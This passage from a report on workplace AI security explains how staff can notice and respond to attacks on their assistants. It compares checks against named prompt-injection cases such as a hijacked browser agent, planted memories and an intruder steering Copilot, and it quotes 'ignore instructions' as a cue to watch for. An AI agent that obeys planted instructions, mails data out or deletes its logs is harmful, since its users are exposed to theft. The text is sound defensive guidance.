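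The last column shows who could have found a trace, though they might not have done so. IT departments can also do more with a trace than one worker can. For planted memories, for example, Microsoft provides a search that lists the employees who clicked a suspicious link, if the company uses Microsoft's link-checking service.

### Comparing an answer with its source

This check would have caught the false password warning in Gemini's summary and the change of bank details in Dana's printing invoice. It would have missed the phishing campaign that Barracuda reported, because the visible email also contained the request.

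When an AI tool relies on a false web page, whether a worker can spot the error depends on what they compare the answer with. Opening the link to Germain's hot dog article would not have revealed the error, because the article matched the answers based on it. Checking the airline's own website would have exposed the fake phone numbers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a version of this check to organisations. It advises confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, and suggests having agents check one another's work. Both methods depend on the sources being independent, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers about the hot dog champion were not independent of each other.

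The comparison can easily miss a planted memory, because every fact in a biased recommendation may be accurate, with the bias lying in which product comes first. It does not help against EchoLeak, stolen sign-ins, the sidebars or the altered Amazon Q, because those attacks did not need to change an answer. It would not have caught the hijacked Comet either, because a correct summary of the Reddit page would not have revealed what the agent did in the mailbox.

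### Reading a record

Workers can usually open several records themselves, including the devices signed in to an account, the assistant's stored memories, the browser's extensions, the connected apps and the sent mail. Checking these records would have exposed more of the nine cases than any other kind of check. The memory list contained the planted note, and the hijacked Comet left its reply on Reddit. The extension list showed the fake sidebars and the version number of Amazon Q, but only someone who had read a warning would have known what they meant. A session list can reveal a thief who signed in with a stolen password, but perhaps not one who copied a session token.

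No record the worker could see would have revealed EchoLeak or a poisoned model. Those records would not have shown the altered summary or the false web page either, because nothing in the worker's account had changed.

Workers can also check their mailbox rules. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes an attack, presented by Barracuda at the August 2026 conference, that began in one employee's mailbox. The attacker had Copilot write an email to the chief executive in that employee's style. The executive clicked a link to an invoice, which led through a server that copied the session token as the executive signed in. The attacker then created an inbox rule to hide security notifications and, with a single request, had Copilot summarise recent financial messages into a list of invoices and pending transfers.

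Anyone relying on an alert email would have missed this, but the rule would have been visible in the mailbox settings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells people to look for a related trick, in which a rule forwards copies of their email to a thief, who can then use the messages to reset passwords. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, warns that forwarding can continue after the owner has recovered the account and changed the password.

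Company records can make an attack look legitimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. The logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things, which delays the discovery.

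The IT department can see that an account sent a message or approved an app, but often only the account's owner knows whether they asked for it. The owner may have to check soon, since a hijacked agent can delete the messages it sent. The Australian guidance recommends that agents be unable to alter logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

### Sensing that something is odd

Workers can see some signs directly, such as a browser agent opening a mailbox when the task was to summarise a web page, or Copilot running a request that nobody typed. These events have few innocent explanations. Most of the nine cases had no sign this clear, and a worker would have had at most a vague impression that something was wrong.

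Li and colleagues provide the best figures on how often people think something is odd. Participants who saw an alert that interrupted their work reported something odd, or were unsure, in 25% of tasks. The rate was 14.1% across all three kinds of warning, and 19.6% among people who said they had relied on their own judgement. The study did not measure the false-alarm rate, which matters more than the 25% in ordinary work, where attacks are rare.

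### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant in 10,000 sessions, and an attack happens in 10 of them. People notice 25% of the attacks and raise a false alarm in 5% of the normal sessions. The 25% comes from Li and colleagues' experiment, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Attack | Normal session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises an alarm | 2.5 | 499.5 | 502 |
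| Nobody raises an alarm | 7.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,498 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 2.5 of the 502 alarms are real, or about one in 200. Normal sessions outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. The absence of an alarm barely lowers the chance that a session contains an attack, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,270 when nobody feels that anything is odd.

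Reducing false alarms helps more than noticing more attacks. If people noticed all ten attacks but raised false alarms at the same rate, one in 51 alarms would be correct. If they noticed a quarter of the attacks but raised false alarms in 1% of normal sessions, one in 41 would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to software that warns about suspicious output.

Nobody knows how often workplace assistants are attacked. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on roughly one public web page in 124,000. If attacks were that rare and an assistant read one page per session, only about one alarm in 25,000 would be real. Attackers have more reason to target a company's inbox than a random web page, so the share of real alarms is probably higher for email.

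Workers should not ignore a feeling just because it is usually wrong. A two-minute check for each of the 502 alarms would take about 17 hours in total, or ten minutes each for 100 employees. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding two or three attacks, provided the check can reveal them. Sending all 502 alarms to the IT department, or changing every password each time, would take far longer, and people would soon stop reporting.

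### Why an unknown device is stronger evidence than a feeling

A sign is strong evidence if it appears much more often during attacks than in normal use. In the example, an odd feeling occurs in 25% of attacks and 5% of normal sessions, so it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. An unexplained device in the account's list of sign-ins would be stronger evidence if it appeared in a quarter of attacks but only 0.1% of normal sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would produce 2.5 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so one alarm in five would be real. These percentages are also invented, and they fit attacks that use stolen passwords better than attacks that never add a device.

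The 0.1% figure applies only after the worker has ruled out ordinary explanations. Many sign-in entries look unfamiliar at first, for example because of a VPN. The worker can compare the time of the sign-in with a calendar, check which of their own devices uses that browser, and ask whether a colleague shares the account. These checks remove false alarms without removing real ones, whereas a worker who only has a feeling that something is wrong has little to test. Someone in IT can also examine the entry and judge it independently.

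A feeling that something is odd and a record of devices are more useful together. If the two signs arise independently, a worker who has the feeling and then finds an unexplained device has slightly better than an even chance of having found an attack. The feeling is therefore a good reason to check the record. A clean record is less informative, because three quarters of the attacks in this example leave no device in the list.

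### Official advice compared with the cases

NCSC's *Recovering a hacked account* (2018) lists five signs: being unable to log in, changed security settings, messages the owner doesn't recognise, logins from strange places or at unusual times, and unauthorised payments. A person can confirm each of these, so they are much better evidence than a general sense of unease. The list best suits cases of stolen passwords, but unfamiliar messages would also have been a sign in the Comet case.

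The NCSC last reviewed that page in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The page does not mention unfamiliar AI conversations, altered memories or unknown connectors. Being unable to log in is also an unlikely sign of a copied session, because a thief who already has access doesn't need to change the password.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre has newer advice specifically about AI, divided into measures for people, company processes and technology. Only two of the ten measures on its page about planted instructions are in the people category. In May, the US agency CISA (2026) announced the Australian-led guidance, which it co-authored. The guidance is for organisations that build, sell or run agents, and contains no separate advice for their employees.

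The next table sets the main recommendations against the cases. "No" marks advice that an individual worker could not follow.

| Advice | Where it comes from | Cases where it could help | Could a worker follow it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for unfamiliar logins, messages and payments | NCSC | Stolen sign-in, Comet | Yes |
| Check important facts with a trusted source before acting | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Hidden text, false web page | Yes |
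| Watch for phrases such as "ignore instructions" | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Some planted instructions | Only if the text is visible |
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data | Australian Cyber Security Centre | EchoLeak, Comet | Partly, because the employer chooses many of the tools |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Both centres | Comet | Only if the tool asks |
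| Separate instructions from the material a model reads | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | EchoLeak, hidden text, Comet | No |
| Check what an assistant stores in its memory, and make entries expire | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Planted memory | No, although workers can review the list |
| Record an agent's requests, internal steps and actions | Both centres | EchoLeak, Comet | No |
| Allow only approved tools and versions | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Fake sidebars | No, although workers can avoid unapproved tools |

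The advice to look for suspicious phrases is the most likely to mislead. It is listed as a measure for people, but many attackers hide the text from them. Aim's EchoLeak email was readable but contained no suspicious phrases. Looking for phrases works better when an AI tool opens with a request already filled in, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

The advice to approve actions is sound, but it only works if the tool is designed to ask. The Australian guidance makes a system's designers or operators responsible for deciding when it must ask a person, so that an agent can't make that decision itself. A worker whose tool never asks can only disconnect the mailbox or stop using the tool for that task.

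The altered Amazon Q was a genuine update from a trusted company, so a list of approved tools would probably not have stopped it unless somebody had examined the new version first. None of the advice gives a worker a way to detect poisoned training data.

The NCSC's general position on planted instructions implies that workers can't be expected to prevent them. David C, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, argues that organisations should try to reduce the risk and the impact, because no fix will remove the problem. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Before connecting an assistant to a mailbox or a bank account, a worker can likewise ask how bad the result would be if the assistant followed a stranger's instructions there.

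### What to do on suspicion

A vague feeling that something is wrong is reason enough for a quick check, and the steps below are warranted once the worker finds something definite, such as a payment request with no source or a message they never wrote. The first three steps apply to almost any attack, while ending sessions matters mainly when an attacker may have access to an account.

The first step is to stop the task. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also puts stopping first in its advice to individuals, and tells them not to send any more information. Using an agent's stop control is safer than closing the window, because an agent in the cloud may keep working, and the Reprompt attack continued after the victim closed the chat. With a suspicious summary or search answer, stopping means holding the payment or not calling the number.

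A false alarm at this stage usually wastes only a few minutes, so workers shouldn't need permission to stop a task. Company policy should name the exceptions, such as an agent halfway through a payroll run, where an abrupt stop could do damage.

**Keeping evidence.** The worker should note the time, copy the request and the answer, and take a screenshot of anything that may disappear, such as an unknown device that drops off the device list once it is signed out. Screenshots don't capture hidden text, so the original email is more useful than a picture of it. The worker should leave the email where it is and tell IT where to find it, because forwarding it could expose a colleague's assistant to the planted instructions. The assistant's own explanation of what happened is not a reliable substitute for these records.

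This should take a minute or two. If an agent is still sending messages or money is leaving an account, staff should report that first. The organisation should set a policy on where staff store this material, which may include customers' data, and on whether they may delete a planted memory or extension themselves or should leave it for IT to examine.

UK Government Security tells government staff to report any suspected breach through their department's security procedures. The NCSC advises individuals to first contact the account provider, but for a company account the IT department is usually the better first contact because it can look for the same attack elsewhere. The most useful detail a worker can add is what they had asked the tool to do, so that IT can identify which of the recorded actions were unauthorised.

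A worker should report by phone or in person if an intruder may be reading their mailbox. In the attack Barracuda presented, the intruder was already using an employee's real account and could have read or answered an emailed report. If money has been lost, the NCSC advises telling the bank and the UK's Report Fraud service. A company needs to decide in advance who calls its bank and whom staff should contact at night.

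Policy also has to cover tools that the employer never approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports Microsoft research that found 71% of UK employees had used such tools. The NCSC expects this to continue, because staff take up new services faster than organisations can assess them. IT may have no records of an unapproved assistant, so it depends even more on the worker's account of what happened. Workers who expect to be disciplined for using the tool may say nothing. A company that wants these reports would do better to promise not to punish workers who report honestly.

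A worker can end sessions and disconnect connectors more safely on a phone or a computer that IT has checked than on one that may have an infostealer on it. The NCSC lists updating devices sixth, after changing passwords, which is too late if the computer is infected.

The order of the other repairs matters too. Stop! Think Fraud, a UK government campaign, tells people to remove unwanted forwarding rules, then change the password, then log out everywhere. A thief who still receives the owner's email could use it to reset the new password, and one who still knows the old password could sign back in after being logged out. For an AI account, the worker should also disconnect the mailbox, file store and any other connectors, remove unfamiliar apps, and cancel API keys separately.

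Company policy should specify whether workers do this themselves. IT may want to examine an intruder's session before it ends, and a managed account may need an administrator to cancel every session. Waiting gives the intruder more time, so the policy should let the worker go ahead if IT hasn't replied within a set time, perhaps 15 minutes. It should also cover whether to leave an infected computer switched on.

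The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prepare a plan for when an agent "did something it shouldn't". The plan should cover containing the damage, replacing tokens, reviewing access, telling the people affected, and who decides when to restore the agent's connectors. Before they are restored, someone should check the assistant's memory and the mailbox rules, because a planted note or a forwarding rule could remain after all the passwords have changed.
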